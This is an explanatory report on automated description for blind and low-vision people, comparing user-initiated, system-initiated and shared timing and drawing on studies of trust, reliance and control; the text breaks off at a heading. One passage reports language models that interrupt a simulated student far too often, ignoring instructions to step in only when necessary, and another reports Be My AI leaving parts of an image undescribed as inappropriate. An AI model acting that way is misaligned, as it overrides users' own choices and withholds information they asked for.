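# Who decides when a machine describes: user control, trust and reliance in automated description systems

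## What automated description is and what control over it means

Automated description is the use of software to put into words what is in an image, a video or a person's surroundings. Its main users are blind and low-vision people, who usually hear the descriptions through a phone or computer. Newer systems use multimodal models, AI models that take in images or video as well as text and answer in words.

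Designers of an automated description system must decide who controls when it speaks. They can leave the timing to users, on the theory that this will make them feel more in control. They can leave it to the system, which may be better at detecting when something worth describing is on the screen. They can also divide the decision between the user and the system.

### Audio description and the videos that lack it

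Audio description is the older, human-made form of description. A narrator describes what a video shows but its soundtrack does not convey, such as actions, scene changes and on-screen text. Audio description is also called "video description" or "described video", according to *Description of Visual Information*, a guide from the web standards body W3C. The narrator normally speaks during natural pauses in the soundtrack. When those pauses are too short, extended description stops the video while the narrator talks.

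At their middle level, AA, the main international guidelines for accessible websites require audio description for prerecorded video with sound, but most online video has none. Writing and recording descriptions by hand is slow, and Cheema, Seifi and Fazli (2025), in *Describe Now*, consider it hopeless to do this for everything that people upload, even with volunteers helping on sites such as YouDescribe. Many creators also don't know that audio description exists. Adams (2026), in *Audio Description*, suspects that most of them have never considered it for their own videos, though they know about captions.

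YouTube lets creators add a separate description track that viewers can switch on, but Lewis (2023) points out in *How to create audio descriptions for accessible YouTube videos* that the descriptions have to fit between the existing lines of speech. If a presenter never stops talking, the creator has to publish a second version of the video with extended description.

### From frames to speech

Software can at least keep up with the volume. Cheema and colleagues built a prototype for a study with 20 blind and low-vision viewers. The software takes one still frame from each second of a video and sends the frames, ten at a time, with written instructions to GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI multimodal model from 2023. The model returns ten short texts, one for each second, so a one-minute video takes six rounds and yields 60 descriptions. When the viewer presses a key, the video pauses and a synthetic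 voice reads the text for the second that has just played.

The instructions came from handbooks for professional describers. The team collected 154 guidelines and kept 42, such as one saying that descriptions should convey facial expressions, especially when they contradict the dialogue. Besides duplicates, the team dropped the guidelines about timing, context and sound, because they had no way to make the model apply them. With no guidelines on when to speak, the software left that decision to the viewer, who pressed a key to get a description.

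The team also generated every description in advance, because live generation causes delays and the same request can produce different words each time. Their viewers therefore never had the waits that users of a live system may face.

A few mistakes got through. The model described each batch of ten frames without any record of earlier batches, and its descriptions of a cooking video switched from pork ribs to chicken wings halfway through. Another description began "Same as description 5", which doesn't help a listener who never heard description 5. GPT-4 Vision is an old model, and newer ones can process far more of a video at once, so these particular errors may become less common. But a synthetic voice reads wrong sentences as smoothly as right ones, and listeners who can't see the video have little to check them against.

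### What people can use in late 2026

People have many tools for describing photographs and screens. Be My Eyes, a free service with a million users and ten million sighted volunteers, offers an AI describer, Be My AI, beside its live video calls. Google's Lookout app identifies nearby objects through the phone's camera, according to Android's accessibility page. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (Hall, 2026, *iOS 27 now available*), adding fuller image and screen descriptions to VoiceOver, the iPhone's built-in screen reader. For live surroundings, Google launched Guided Vision on 1 October inside Gemini Live, its voice assistant. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) lists its features as real-time descriptions, follow-up questions and spoken cues for aiming the camera, such as "pan right" or "step back". Apple (2026) announced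 a similar feature in May that lets the user press a button on the iPhone and ask about whatever is in the camera's view. Both products come with a warning not to navigate by them. People have the fewest options for online video. They can use a description track if the creator made one, or look for a volunteer's version. Failing that, they can pause the video and have a screen reader describe what is on the screen.

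*勝手に選出👑iOS 27の便利な新機能Top3* (LUCA, 2026), a blind VoiceOver user's review of iOS 27, describes how to get a good still photograph from a home video. LUCA listens to the video, pauses when a sound suggests a good moment, and asks VoiceOver to describe the frame. If necessary, LUCA adjusts the playback position slightly and asks again. The review's example is a photograph of a kitten in mid-jump.

### Four things a user might control

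LUCA is about controlling when a description comes. A user might also control its length, what it covers, and whether it can be changed afterwards. It is easy to confuse these different kinds of control.

In the prototype, users chose the length by pressing C for a description of at most 25 words or D for one of up to 100. Users control coverage by asking questions. In Apple's example, someone points the phone at an energy bill, asks how much it is for, and gets the total and the due date. Users can also make changes in iOS 27 by saving a generated description as the label that VoiceOver will read for a photograph from then on, whereas a viewer can only switch off a finished narration track.

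Control over one of these does not give a user control over the others. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users long answers when they wanted one specific piece of information. A person who photographs something and asks about it has already chosen when to get a description, so more control over timing would not have shortened the answers.

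The principle that users should decide when a description comes concerns only timing. It is hard to test because products and prototypes bundle the four kinds of control together. Someone who presses D chooses both when the description comes and how long it is, so if that person then reports feeling in control, either choice might be the reason.

### Who picks the moment

Suppose a blind viewer is following a video on making dumplings. The presenter says "do it like this", pinches the edge of the dough into pleats, and goes straight on to talk about the filling. The viewer can't tell from the soundtrack what "this" is.

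With *user-initiated delivery*, the machine describes only when the viewer asks. For example, a viewer hears a presenter say "like this", realises that she is missing something, and presses a key. The video stops and a voice describes the presenter's hands. This works only if the cue is audible and the software describes the right frames. The prototype described the second before the key press, so a viewer with quick reactions could press the key on the word "this" and get a description of hands that had not yet moved.

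With *system-initiated delivery*, the machine, or whoever prepared the description, determines when it plays, and the viewer does nothing. A person or a model has gone through the video beforehand and placed a sentence about the pleats in the nearest gap. If the presenter leaves no gap, the system can pause the video and speak. This pausing, called extended description, can also be used when the viewer requests the description.

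In *shared timing*, the system chooses or proposes some moments, and the user can set limits, accept, decline or ask for more. A soft tone after "do it like this" could signal that a description is ready, and the viewer could play it or skip it. Or she might tell the system at the start to describe hand movements and skip the kitchen. TalkBack, Android's screen reader, has offered a version of this for still images since 2024. According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), a small model on the phone generates a description automatically, and a user who wants more can open a menu and send the image to a larger model on Google's servers.

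The phrase "human in the loop", which people sometimes use for user-initiated delivery, can mislead. In machine learning it often means a person who improves the model by labelling examples or correcting its errors. The viewer with the dumplings triggers the output but doesn't correct it, so if it is wrong, the system will be just as wrong for the next viewer. Her role is closer to what the phrase means in debates about autonomous weapons, which is a person who has to start the action.

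### Perceived control, trust and reliance

*Perceived control* is how much users feel that they determine what happens. Researchers measure it through ratings or interviews, and it can differ from how much control users actually have. For example, a viewer who can press a key to get a description at any point in a video can still feel that she is losing control of it.

*Trust* is a user's belief or attitude that they can depend on the output. Researchers mostly measure this with ratings, too. *Reliance* is what users do with the output, and it can be measured by watching whether they act on it. *Over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist that over-reliance is an action, not a feeling. They add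 that trust is only one of its causes, since people also rely on a system to save time or effort.

Someone can distrust a system and still over-rely on it. Suppose Ana and Ben each hear 20 descriptions while they cook, 15 right and 5 wrong, and then rate the system from 1, "not at all trustworthy", to 7, "completely trustworthy". Ana gives it a low rating, but she went along with most of what she heard because she had guests coming and nobody to ask. Ben rates it highly, even though he stopped when a description didn't match what he could smell or feel.

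| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Right descriptions acted on | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Wrong descriptions acted on | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All descriptions acted on | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 0% |

From the ratings, we would have expected the opposite. Counting how often each of them followed the system doesn't help either, because the total is 16 for both. To see that Ana is the one who has the problem, the researcher has to count the right and wrong descriptions separately, which requires knowing which descriptions were right.

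Experiments on other kinds of AI advice usually measure reliance more strictly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did so. In 20 of them, participants made a decision alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. This design lets researchers tell whether someone who ended up agreeing with good advice had switched from a wrong answer or had agreed all along. It also shows whether people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is bad.

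The method works poorly for description because a viewer who cannot see the dumplings often has no first answer against which to measure a change of mind. Studies of description have to look instead at how people act on it, for example whether they pleat the dough or cook the ribs for as long as chicken needs.

These counts also leave out cases where the user never asks for a description. If Ana never presses the key at "do it like this", the system produces no description for her to accept or reject, so her badly sealed dumplings count as neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. A system that makes people ask may therefore reduce the number of wrong descriptions they act on simply because they hear fewer descriptions. Their *rate* of over-reliance, the share of wrong descriptions they accept once they hear them, could stay the same.

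## The case for letting the viewer decide when a description is spoken

People who favour user-initiated delivery object to fixed narration because somebody else has decided, before the video begins, what a blind viewer may know about it. In *Describe Now*, a study in which viewers pressed a key to get a description, one participant said that with ordinary audio description "what is described is already predetermined". Another said that blind people have had very little described to them, and "very little say" in how it was done. *Audio Description Customization* (Natalie, Chang and colleagues, 2024) calls current descriptions "unalterable by end users".

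A describer has to leave out most of the picture, including some things that matter. Hannah Thompson (2018), in *Audio Description: Turning Access to Film into Cinema Art*, gives an example from a short documentary about John, who is losing his sight and doesn't want to learn to use a white cane. John meets a man with a guide dog in a pub, and the camera cuts to a folded white cane on their table. Thompson takes the cane as a symbol of the difference between the two men, but the describer never mentions it. Blind people in the audience could discover the omission only because the organisers of one screening, including Thompson, had played the narration aloud to sighted viewers too. Thompson quotes the scholars Georgina Kleege and Scott Wallin, who call this filtering "unavoidably subjective". If they are right, even a more careful describer would still be choosing for the viewer.

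A key that requests descriptions only partly solves this problem. A viewer would have learned about the cane only if they happened to press the key during that shot, and because a folded cane makes no sound, the cane itself would not have prompted them to press it.

### Needs differ by viewer, video and occasion

Viewers would want different things even from a describer who missed nothing important. Jiang, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *It's Kind of Context Dependent*, surveyed 85 blind and low-vision people, then interviewed 15 blind people and played them clips without description. About 32% of survey respondents used audio description whenever it was available, and another 12% watched only videos that had it. But 14% used it only for certain videos, situations or platforms. One of them liked it for films but disliked it at concerts, where the describer ends up "talking in the middle of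 a song".

What interviewees wanted from descriptions depended on the video. Layne wanted how-to videos to explain actions in "excruciatingly painful detail", but worried that descriptions would be more disruptive than helpful in YouTube philosophy essays, where the speaker hardly stops. Julia wanted to get the joke in a comedy at the same moment as everyone else. For music videos, two people wanted descriptions spoken over the song and two wanted the video to stop for them, so no single narration track could suit all four.

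Viewers also differ in which descriptions they find useful. One viewer in *Describe Now* said that long descriptions gave him a picture in his mind, while another, blind from birth, got nothing from mentions of colour. *SPICA* (Ning, Wimer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split among users of a tool for exploring the objects in a video. Some wanted exhaustive accounts of each frame, and others wanted a short summary that wouldn't interrupt. *ADx3* (2026) concluded that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach" and let viewers ask for extra details as they watch.

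The occasion matters too, even for the same person and video. Participants in *Describe Now* liked using the key when they watched a film a second time and could look for details they had missed, but they were less keen on it when watching with others. One said a sighted friend would be "so bored" by the constant stopping.

All this is good evidence against giving everyone the same description. It is weaker evidence for a key that lets viewers decide when a description is spoken, because they could state many of these preferences before the video starts. Jiang and colleagues recommend a slider or menu for the level of detail, ideally with different settings for different kinds of video. Natalie and colleagues found that 12 blind and low-vision people understood videos better and felt more immersed in them when they could customise the descriptions. But customising can mean changing a description's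 length or style without changing its timing.

Viewers' needs differ, but to justify giving viewers a key that triggers descriptions, supporters must also argue that some needs arise during the video and that only the viewer can detect them. This seems plausible. A describer can hear the presenter say "like this", but can't tell whether a particular viewer has done the task before, understands the presenter's accent, or can see enough of the screen to follow.

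Some viewers already choose when to get a description, without a special tool. Isaac, another of Jiang and colleagues' interviewees, pauses educational videos when they show an infographic and runs an image-recognition app to fill in what he missed. Haley watches live streams from a kitten sanctuary and asks in the chat for someone to describe the kittens. But Diana's favourite descriptions come from her wife, who stops a reality dating show whenever she sees something like a "ridiculous bathing suit". Diana doesn't choose those moments, and she liked some of the descriptions enough to send typed copies to blind friends.

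### Twenty viewers and two keys

Cheema and colleagues built their prototype to see what happens when viewers control when descriptions are spoken. Their 20 participants were aged 27 to 79. Fourteen were blind, three were legally blind and three had low vision. Each joined a 75-minute session over Zoom, practised with the keys, then watched seven videos once each, in random order. The videos lasted 52 to 107 seconds and covered cooking, beauty, pets, fitness, education, animated film and a personal blog.

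The team tried limits from 25 to 200 words before settling on 25 for the C key and 100 for the D key. At 200, the model's descriptions were sometimes rambling, and descriptions of 50 and 75 words were hard to tell apart.

The choice of videos probably favored the keys. After a blind volunteer tried 14 videos in a pilot, the team ruled out those that relied mainly on speech, because they didn't need describing, and those with only a music soundtrack, which needed describing but gave listeners too few clues about when to press a key. The remaining seven all had speech and something to see. In the beauty video, for example, a woman says "stop wearing your top like this" and points at her top. The results therefore don't cover how-to videos with only background music and on-screen text, a kind that one of Jiang and colleagues' interviewees said "just sounds like music to me".

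After each video, participants rated three statements, none of them about control, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statements that the descriptions made watching more efficient and that they helped with understanding the visual content each had a median rating of 4. The median for enjoyment was 3, which is neutral, and participants blamed the way the video stopped for each description. The ratings did not differ significantly between genres.

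The team also logged every key press. It reported these average gaps between requests:

| Video | Mean gap between requests | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Film and animation | 5.9 seconds | 2.6 |
| Pets and animals | 7.9 seconds | 2.9 |
| Health and fitness | 10.5 seconds | 4.6 |
| Education | 12.3 seconds | 5.9 |

With only one video per genre, these are differences between clips, not necessarily between genres. A slow film might have produced longer gaps than a fast lesson, and Cheema and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the gaps, partly for this reason. Participants asked for short descriptions more often than long ones (an average of 5.42 requests against 3.58), but the standard deviations (5.26 and 3.95) were about as large as the averages because some people pressed constantly and others hardly at all. Several stuck to one length throughout. The low-vision participants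 pressed less than the blind ones, perhaps because they could see part of what was happening.

Six participants preferred ready-made narration for entertainment because they wanted to be immersed in it, and nine thought the keys suited instruction, such as cooking and workout videos. Yet participants pressed the keys most often during the animated film and least often during the chemistry lesson. Frequent pressing is therefore poor evidence that viewers like the keys, since it may only mean that a clip is hard to follow without description.

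### How they decided when to press

Eight participants said they listened to the soundtrack for a good moment to press. Many waited for a pause to avoid interrupting someone who was speaking. Others pressed when a presenter said something like "do it like this", when a change in background noise suggested a new scene, or when they heard a sound they couldn't identify. One of them said, "Chopping up something, okay what?" During the cooking video, some pressed because they found the presenter's accent hard to follow, although the presenter was explaining every step.

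Some of the cues came from outside the soundtrack. Three people pressed early in a video to find out where they were. People with some sight noticed on-screen text and asked for a description to find out what it said. Those who were bored by a video asked for less description. Three participants said they had pressed more or less at random.

These accounts support the idea that viewers know things about their own needs that a describer doesn't. Someone preparing a narration track can't tell whether a viewer is bored, finds an accent difficult or has partial sight. However, anyone listening to the soundtrack can notice cues such as pauses and phrases like "do it like this", and software can detect them too.

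### What they said about control

In the interviews, participants repeatedly brought up control. They liked being able to "seek information" when they wanted it and compared the prototype to having a live human describer beside them. Some felt more active as viewers. One called interactive description an "absolutely mind-blowing layer" on top of the video. Three imagined saving the descriptions they had requested for themselves or others to use later.

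The researchers' list of interview questions doesn't contain the word "control", so participants seem to have raised the subject themselves, which makes their remarks more convincing. But the researchers did call the descriptions "user-driven" in the questions, which hints at what was supposed to be good about them.

Some of the praise was for having descriptions at all. One participant longed for a full description of somebody playing *The Legend of Zelda*, and another wanted a quick way to find out what a video was about before moving on. Both would gain from any system that could describe the many videos that have no descriptions. It isn't clear how much more they would gain from choosing when a description is spoken.

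### What the keys cost them

The same people described several drawbacks. They had to follow the video while judging whether they were missing something, which was tiring when a clip was full of information or had few silences. One participant said of the pets video, in which a dog runs an obstacle course, that "it's just really challenging to keep up with that".

Stopping the video also made it harder to follow. One participant said "it's easy to forget what was happening in the video" if you ask for too many descriptions. He was one of the five people who otherwise found the prototype pleasant to use.

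Some participants also worried that they would miss something important if they asked for too few descriptions, especially in fast videos, where they could hear that the scene had changed but couldn't press quickly enough to keep up. One responded by pressing more: "I was requesting descriptions too often, because I couldn't make those judgment calls." The short descriptions sometimes made the worry worse by mentioning on-screen text without reading it out. One man imagined that the text might be a secret formula that every sighted viewer could see.

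Three participants found constant activation overwhelming and unpleasant. One of them, a 79-year-old man with low vision, still thought the descriptions were really helpful for reading on-screen text. Five participants said they needed more time with the new method. Practice might well reduce the strain, but a single session can't show whether it does.

In these accounts, a viewer who can ask for a description at any moment is also responsible for deciding when to ask. Cheema and colleagues suggest using sounds or vibrations to mark moments worth asking about, which would shift part of that responsibility back to the system.

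### Errors, doubts and an older model

The team knowingly left in the few errors its 2023 model made, partly to see how people would react. At least one participant could tell from the presenter's speech in the cooking video that the model "kept saying pork was chicken". She concluded that such descriptions shouldn't be used for things like exams.

Another participant doubted a description that was correct. The software mentioned a dog long before anybody in the pets video did, and he suspected that the AI was "calling something else a dog" until the speaker confirmed there was one. In both the pork and the dog cases, the viewer settled the doubt by listening to the soundtrack, which won't help when nobody in the video names the thing described. Four participants trusted AI descriptions less than human ones.

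Six participants also complained that the descriptions were no use for following instructions. The model worked from single frames, so it could describe a woman with one knee raised but not which arm and leg to move first. This was a serious weakness because people wanted the keys most for following instructions. A newer model might fix it, but not the mental load, the loss of continuity or the fear of missing something, which come mostly from having to decide when to ask for a description.

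### No group without the keys

Cheema and colleagues had no comparison group that heard scheduled descriptions, so when participants said they had more control, they were comparing the prototype with their memories of ordinary audio description. Those memories usually came from films and television, with human describers and different subject matter. The prototype also let participants choose the length of descriptions as well as when to hear them. The study is good evidence that people can feel this kind of delivery gives them control, but it doesn't show how much more control they felt than they would have with the same descriptions on a schedule, or whether the timing was the reason.

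A study could test this by playing the same descriptions to a second group at the moments the first group chose. Both groups would hear the same thing, but only the first would have chosen the timing. If the first group still reported more control, the choice of timing would be the likely cause.

The study didn't measure reliance either. Participants had nothing to cook and no exercise to copy, so a wrong description could not lead them to do something wrong. The researchers had them write short summaries of three videos to make them pay attention, but reported no accuracy scores. We can't tell how many people would have believed the description of chicken wings if the presenter hadn't mentioned pork.

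In the researchers' next tool, *ViDscribe* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2026), software again chose the exact moments for descriptions, but users set how often they came and how long they were. Over a week of use, the eight blind participants moved towards shorter, less frequent descriptions.

### When people already choose every moment

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied blind people who already had full control over when they received a description. Its 11 participants used Be My AI, which describes a photograph after the user takes it and then answers questions about it. Each participant did five practice tasks in the lab, such as finding an exit door, then used the app at home for ten days and discussed the results in an interview. Together they produced 418 exchanges, 55 in the lab and 363 in their diaries.

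Participants could start a description whenever they liked, but Be My AI did not let them send a question with the first photograph, so they had to hear a general description before asking anything. Six of the 11 considered this a serious limitation. After hunting for her keys, one explained, "I have a question [in mind] before I take a picture". In a typical diary exchange, the participant entered 10 words and received 160.

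The researchers taught them five ways of steering the answers:

- saying whether an answer was helpful
- asking for more or less detail
- stating the goal behind a question, for example a low-carbohydrate diet
- giving a reason for wanting or not wanting certain information
- describing what an object looks like so that the app could find it

Participants mostly just asked questions. On average, about three quarters of each person's diary exchanges included a question, and the share was similar in the lab, where the researchers had told them to practise steering. One participant compared asking questions to googling and doubted that the other methods would ever come naturally.

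They also invented their own methods. Nine broke a task into smaller questions, such as which shelf a box was on and then how far along the shelf it was. One of them did this after Be My AI left out parts of an image as inappropriate. He wanted everything described neutrally so that he could filter it himself, which is very close to the complaint about human describers. Another told the app that she was blind and couldn't see the edges of the photograph, and it began to describe where things were in relation to the objects around them. A third told the app that her next photograph would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked whether to move left, right, up or down.

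Taking control in these ways took effort, and people tried it less often when they were in a hurry (46% of exchanges) than when they weren't (54%). Hurried users were also the ones who most wanted brief answers, and one suggested a "hurry button". Because the app didn't remember preferences between sessions, anyone who liked short answers had to ask for them again each time.

Heavy steering was often a sign of trouble. In 286 of the 363 diary exchanges, people got what they needed after a few turns with little or no steering. Steering was heaviest in 24 long exchanges, with a median of 10.5 turns, which had mixed results. How often people use their controls would therefore be a poor measure of how much control they have.

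Two other findings suggest caution about the interviews in *Describe Now*. In the lab, 10 of the 11 participants said they liked the idea of describing an object's appearance and expected to use it. At home they described appearance in under 7% of exchanges, often because they didn't know what their belongings looked like. One participant told the app its answer was "helpful" though she hadn't managed to find the door from its answers alone. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suspect that some people wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing. The viewers in *Describe Now* were in a similar position when they praised the prototype and guessed, after about an hour, how often they would use it in daily life.

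Choosing their own questions gave people some protection against errors. When Be My AI read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the label said $69.99. The app corrected the price, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had processed the image again or just repeated his figure. A few people accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs that they couldn't easily check.

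These results apply only partly to video. Someone who photographs a fridge shelf has already decided that there is something to ask about, and the shelf won't change while they ask several questions. About 85% of the diary exchanges took place when the person was in no hurry. A viewer who presses a key to hear a description has to recognize the right moment while the video is playing, and the soundtrack may not indicate when that is.

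## The case for letting the system choose the moment

The main argument for system-initiated delivery is that people who can't see a picture often can't know that it contains something to ask about. A blind viewer usually needs a sound to prompt them to press a key. If something important happens silently, they have no reason to press it and may never learn what they missed. The folded white cane on the pub table is an example, and practice wouldn't help a blind viewer notice it.

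### Changes that people discover by walking into them

Some of the clearest evidence comes from streets and homes rather than video. For *StateScribe*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 33 blind and low-vision people about changes in places they already knew. Respondents often noticed a change only when they collided with something, touched it with a cane or heard about it from someone else. One walked into a metal bus shelter that had replaced a bench. Another said there had been "no commotion or construction noise" to warn her. Nineteen mentioned changes to shop prices or sale signs, which they often didn't notice until the checkout. At home, where many respondents don't use a cane, a chair left in the way made one person fall.

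Some of these people already used apps that describe a photograph on request. Such an app could have told them about the chair, but nobody photographs their own hallway every time they walk through it.

The survey probably understates the problem, since people can report only the changes they eventually discovered. The stakes are lower in video, where missing the white cane doesn't put the viewer in physical danger, but the difficulty is the same.

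Some evidence also suggests that descriptions prompt people to explore a video. The 14 blind and low-vision participants in *SPICA* heard ordinary audio description and could pause to explore individual frames. About 61% of the frames they chose to explore were within five seconds of one that already had a description. One participant said the descriptions made him more curious about what was around them. New sounds prompted people too, but they came just before only 15% of the frames in which participants explored objects.

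This suggests that scheduled descriptions give people something to ask about. The 61% would be weaker evidence if the descriptions came so often that most of the video was within five seconds of one. Some descriptions also stopped the video, so exploring at that point took little extra effort.

### Immersion, company and extra work

A viewer who has to decide when to press a key can't give the story their full attention. Some viewers who tried the request keys still preferred ready-made narration for entertainment. Stopping the video also stops its music and dialogue, and one *SPICA* participant "did not want the original audio track to disappear for long". Narration that fits into the gaps between dialogue doesn't require stopping the video.

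However, extended description also stops the video, whether the user or the system starts it. Interruptions don't always spoil immersion, either. *SPICA*'s participants rated their immersion at 6.25 out of 7 on average with the exploration tools, against 4.29 in the baseline condition. They still had the scheduled descriptions while exploring, so this supports adding user control to a narration track, not replacing the track.

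Scheduled narration also makes it easier to watch with other people, because everyone hears the same thing at the same time and nobody has to wait while one person asks for details. A sighted companion can't always fill in enough of what is missing. One respondent in the survey by Jiang and colleagues watches some films without description because a sighted partner can help, but the two of them won't watch a horror film unless it has description.

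Jiang and colleagues organised their study around "viewing scenarios", which combine the type of video, the platform and the viewer's reason for watching. Scheduled narration seems to suit scenarios where people want to follow a story together and where the timing of a joke or a shock matters. Such scenarios cover much of what people watch, since 64% of the blind and low-vision respondents watched comedy. But narration needs gaps in the soundtrack, and one respondent rejected description for stand-up comedy because it made the comedian hard to hear.

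Automatic description can also be defended as fairer, because a blind viewer with a request key has to work for information that sighted people get without effort. One *SPICA* participant pointed out that exploring every frame of a ten-minute video could easily take an hour. In *TouchScribe*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about ChatGPT's live video mode. Users have to keep asking questions aloud, which takes effort, causes delays and can be awkward in public.

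The fairness argument shows that people shouldn't have to ask for everything, but it gives no reason to stop them from asking when they want to.

### How software finds a moment in a recorded video

When a video is already finished, software can go through all of it before choosing where to speak. Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues (2025), in *DescribePro*, built a tool that does this for people who write audio descriptions. It works in five steps:

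1. It analyses the soundtrack and marks the silent stretches, meaning those with no sound at all.
2. It marks the stretches without speech, including those with music or background noise.
3. It compares the frames to find scene changes.
4. It takes the video in 15-second segments and looks for places where silence, lack of speech and a scene change coincide. If there are none, it prefers a place that is both silent and free of speech, then any stretch without speech, then a silent gap, and finally a scene change alone.
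5. If a chosen stretch is longer than 15 seconds, it splits it in half, and repeats this until every piece is short enough.

The tool then sends GPT-4o, a multimodal model OpenAI released in 2024, one frame for every two seconds of video between the chosen moments. It also sends the model's earlier descriptions, so the model has some chance of staying consistent instead of calling the same food pork ribs in one description and chicken wings in the next.

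Suppose the presenter of the dumpling video says "do it like this" and keeps talking while she pinches the dough. Five seconds later she stops talking for four seconds while music plays and the camera stays still. The software finds no silence and no scene change, so it chooses the four seconds without speech. The model gets the frames that show the pleats even if the viewer doesn't suspect that anything has happened. But the description may come several seconds before or after the pleats appear.

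The software doesn't detect that the pleats matter. Its three signals show where a description would fit, and a scene change shows only that the picture has changed. If the presenter never stops talking, a scene change may be the only signal available.

Nine professional describers and nine novices tested DescribePro by editing descriptions for three short videos. They gave it an average usability score of 72.6 out of 100. They were testing it as a writing tool, so the score doesn't show whether blind viewers would like the moments it chose. Cheema and colleagues call matching descriptions to a video's timing "a major challenge".

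### Live description, where there is no script

Software that describes someone's surroundings can't know what will happen next, so it has to work out from what is happening now whether the user would want to hear something. Researchers at the University of Michigan have built three systems that do this, using camera movement, hand movement and memories of earlier visits.

The oldest of these systems, *WorldScribe* (Chang, Liu and Guo, 2024), tied the length of descriptions to how the user moved a phone camera. If the user turned quickly, the app named objects, such as a laptop, a desk and a lamp. If the user held the camera still, the app treated this as a sign of interest and gave more detail. It used three models of different speeds. One listed objects in about a tenth of a second, another wrote a short sentence in about three seconds, and GPT-4 Vision wrote a detailed description in about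 nine seconds. The app discarded the detailed description if the camera had moved on by then.

WorldScribe could also pause when a conversation started, or speak up when a phone rang. Before building it, the team interviewed five blind or visually impaired people. Some wanted to control such things by hand, while others thought automatic control would be better in urgent or busy situations. Six people then tried the app, and Chang and colleagues concluded that it helped them understand their surroundings. But users don't always hold the camera still because something interests them; they may have stopped to look for a bus pass.

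TouchScribe (2026) tracks the user's hands with a phone hung around the neck. If the user picks up a spice bottle, the app says which hand it can see, then what the object is, then what is on the label. Turning the bottle over starts a new description, and holding a bottle in each hand produces a comparison. Users can also point at an object they are holding to hear its colour, swipe up with two fingers to hear its text, or ask a question aloud.

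Six blind and two low-vision people used TouchScribe for four tasks each, such as sorting spray bottles by scent and finding the chocolate with the most cocoa. They completed 27 of the 32 tasks, typically in five to ten minutes. The researchers also measured how long the app took to respond and how often it was right:

| Output | Average delay | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 5.4 seconds | 92% |
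| Detailed description | 10.3 seconds | 93% |
| Comparison of two objects | 14.0 seconds | 91% |
| Text on the object | 0.6 seconds | 68% |

The delays include time spent listening to earlier descriptions. The text came quickly because the app usually had it ready before the user swiped, but it was often wrong, partly because labels curve around bottles.

Participants rated their sense of control at 5.13 out of 7 on average, the lowest and most varied of the six ratings. One reason may be that the app misread their hands. When it detected a pointing gesture, it was right only 36% of the time. "It restarted whenever I was even just moving a little bit," said one participant, who also saw some benefit, since descriptions might otherwise go on too long. Some people learned to control the timing by taking their hands out of view to make the app pause.

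StateScribe most directly addresses the problem of silent changes. On a first visit, the phone stores one frame per second, along with the distance to objects and the camera's position. When the user returns, the software looks for an earlier frame taken from nearly the same place and angle, and a multimodal model compares it with the current one. The software ignores apparent changes in areas that weren't visible both times, because an object just outside the earlier frame would otherwise seem new. It then announces what has changed and where, for example that a bakery that was open at this time last week now has a "closed" sign.

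The researchers tested StateScribe on recordings of 11 visits each to an office, a mock grocery store and a courtyard, with 291 changes in all. It detected 85% of the changes, and 81% of its announcements were correct. For comparison, they ran a multimodal model on the same recordings without StateScribe's memory. The model detected 70% of the changes but made 1,558 announcements, of which 72% were wrong. Someone walking around with such a system would find that many false announcements hard to tolerate, even though it detects most changes.

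Nine blind and low-vision people then used StateScribe in the same kinds of places, while researchers moved chairs, changed prices and removed signs. Participants correctly described 83% of the changes in the office and the shop, and 90% in the courtyard, though only four completed the courtyard. When participants held the camera, the share of correct announcements fell to 74%. Participants knew to look for changes, and they didn't repeat the tasks without StateScribe, so we can't tell how many more changes it helped them notice.

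Participants identified the removal of a shopping cart only half the time, because they were pointing the camera at the shelves and the cart was at the edge of the frame or outside it. A live system can speak without being asked, but the user still has to aim the camera, and someone who can't see the cart doesn't know to aim at it. Recorded video avoids this problem because somebody else has already aimed the camera.

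Some participants also complained of too much information. One suggested that StateScribe leave out a chair he had already found with his cane.

### Systems that step in too early

The complaint about the chair points to a general objection that a system can't tell what the user already knows. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge when to help. A small model played a student working through 1,500 mathematics, debugging and brain-teaser problems. Four larger models, including GPT-5.2, played teachers. Each teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could either wait or interrupt once with a message.

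The teacher models interrupted 90% of the time, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Telling the models to intervene only when truly necessary made little difference. Of the interruptions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. On a set of 30 brain teasers, human teachers interrupted 74% of the time and the models 94%. The humans typically waited until about three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and the models until about a quarter.

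These results apply only partly to description. A good teacher sometimes stays quiet so that the student can learn by struggling, but a blind viewer learns nothing from struggling to guess what is on the screen. The student was also a piece of software, and models have improved since GPT-5.2. But tutors and live describers both have to guess what somebody else needs before they know how things will turn out.

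Defenders of system timing can reply that this is much less of a problem with recorded video. When Teo and colleagues gave the models the student's complete reasoning and whether the answer was right, the models interrupted only 54% of the time, and in less than 3% of the cases where the student would have succeeded. Software preparing a narration track can likewise process the whole video first. But it still has no information about what the viewer has understood, and comparable information about the student was part of what made the teachers so selective. Letting viewers set the frequency of descriptions in advance might reduce the problem.

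### People who wait for help

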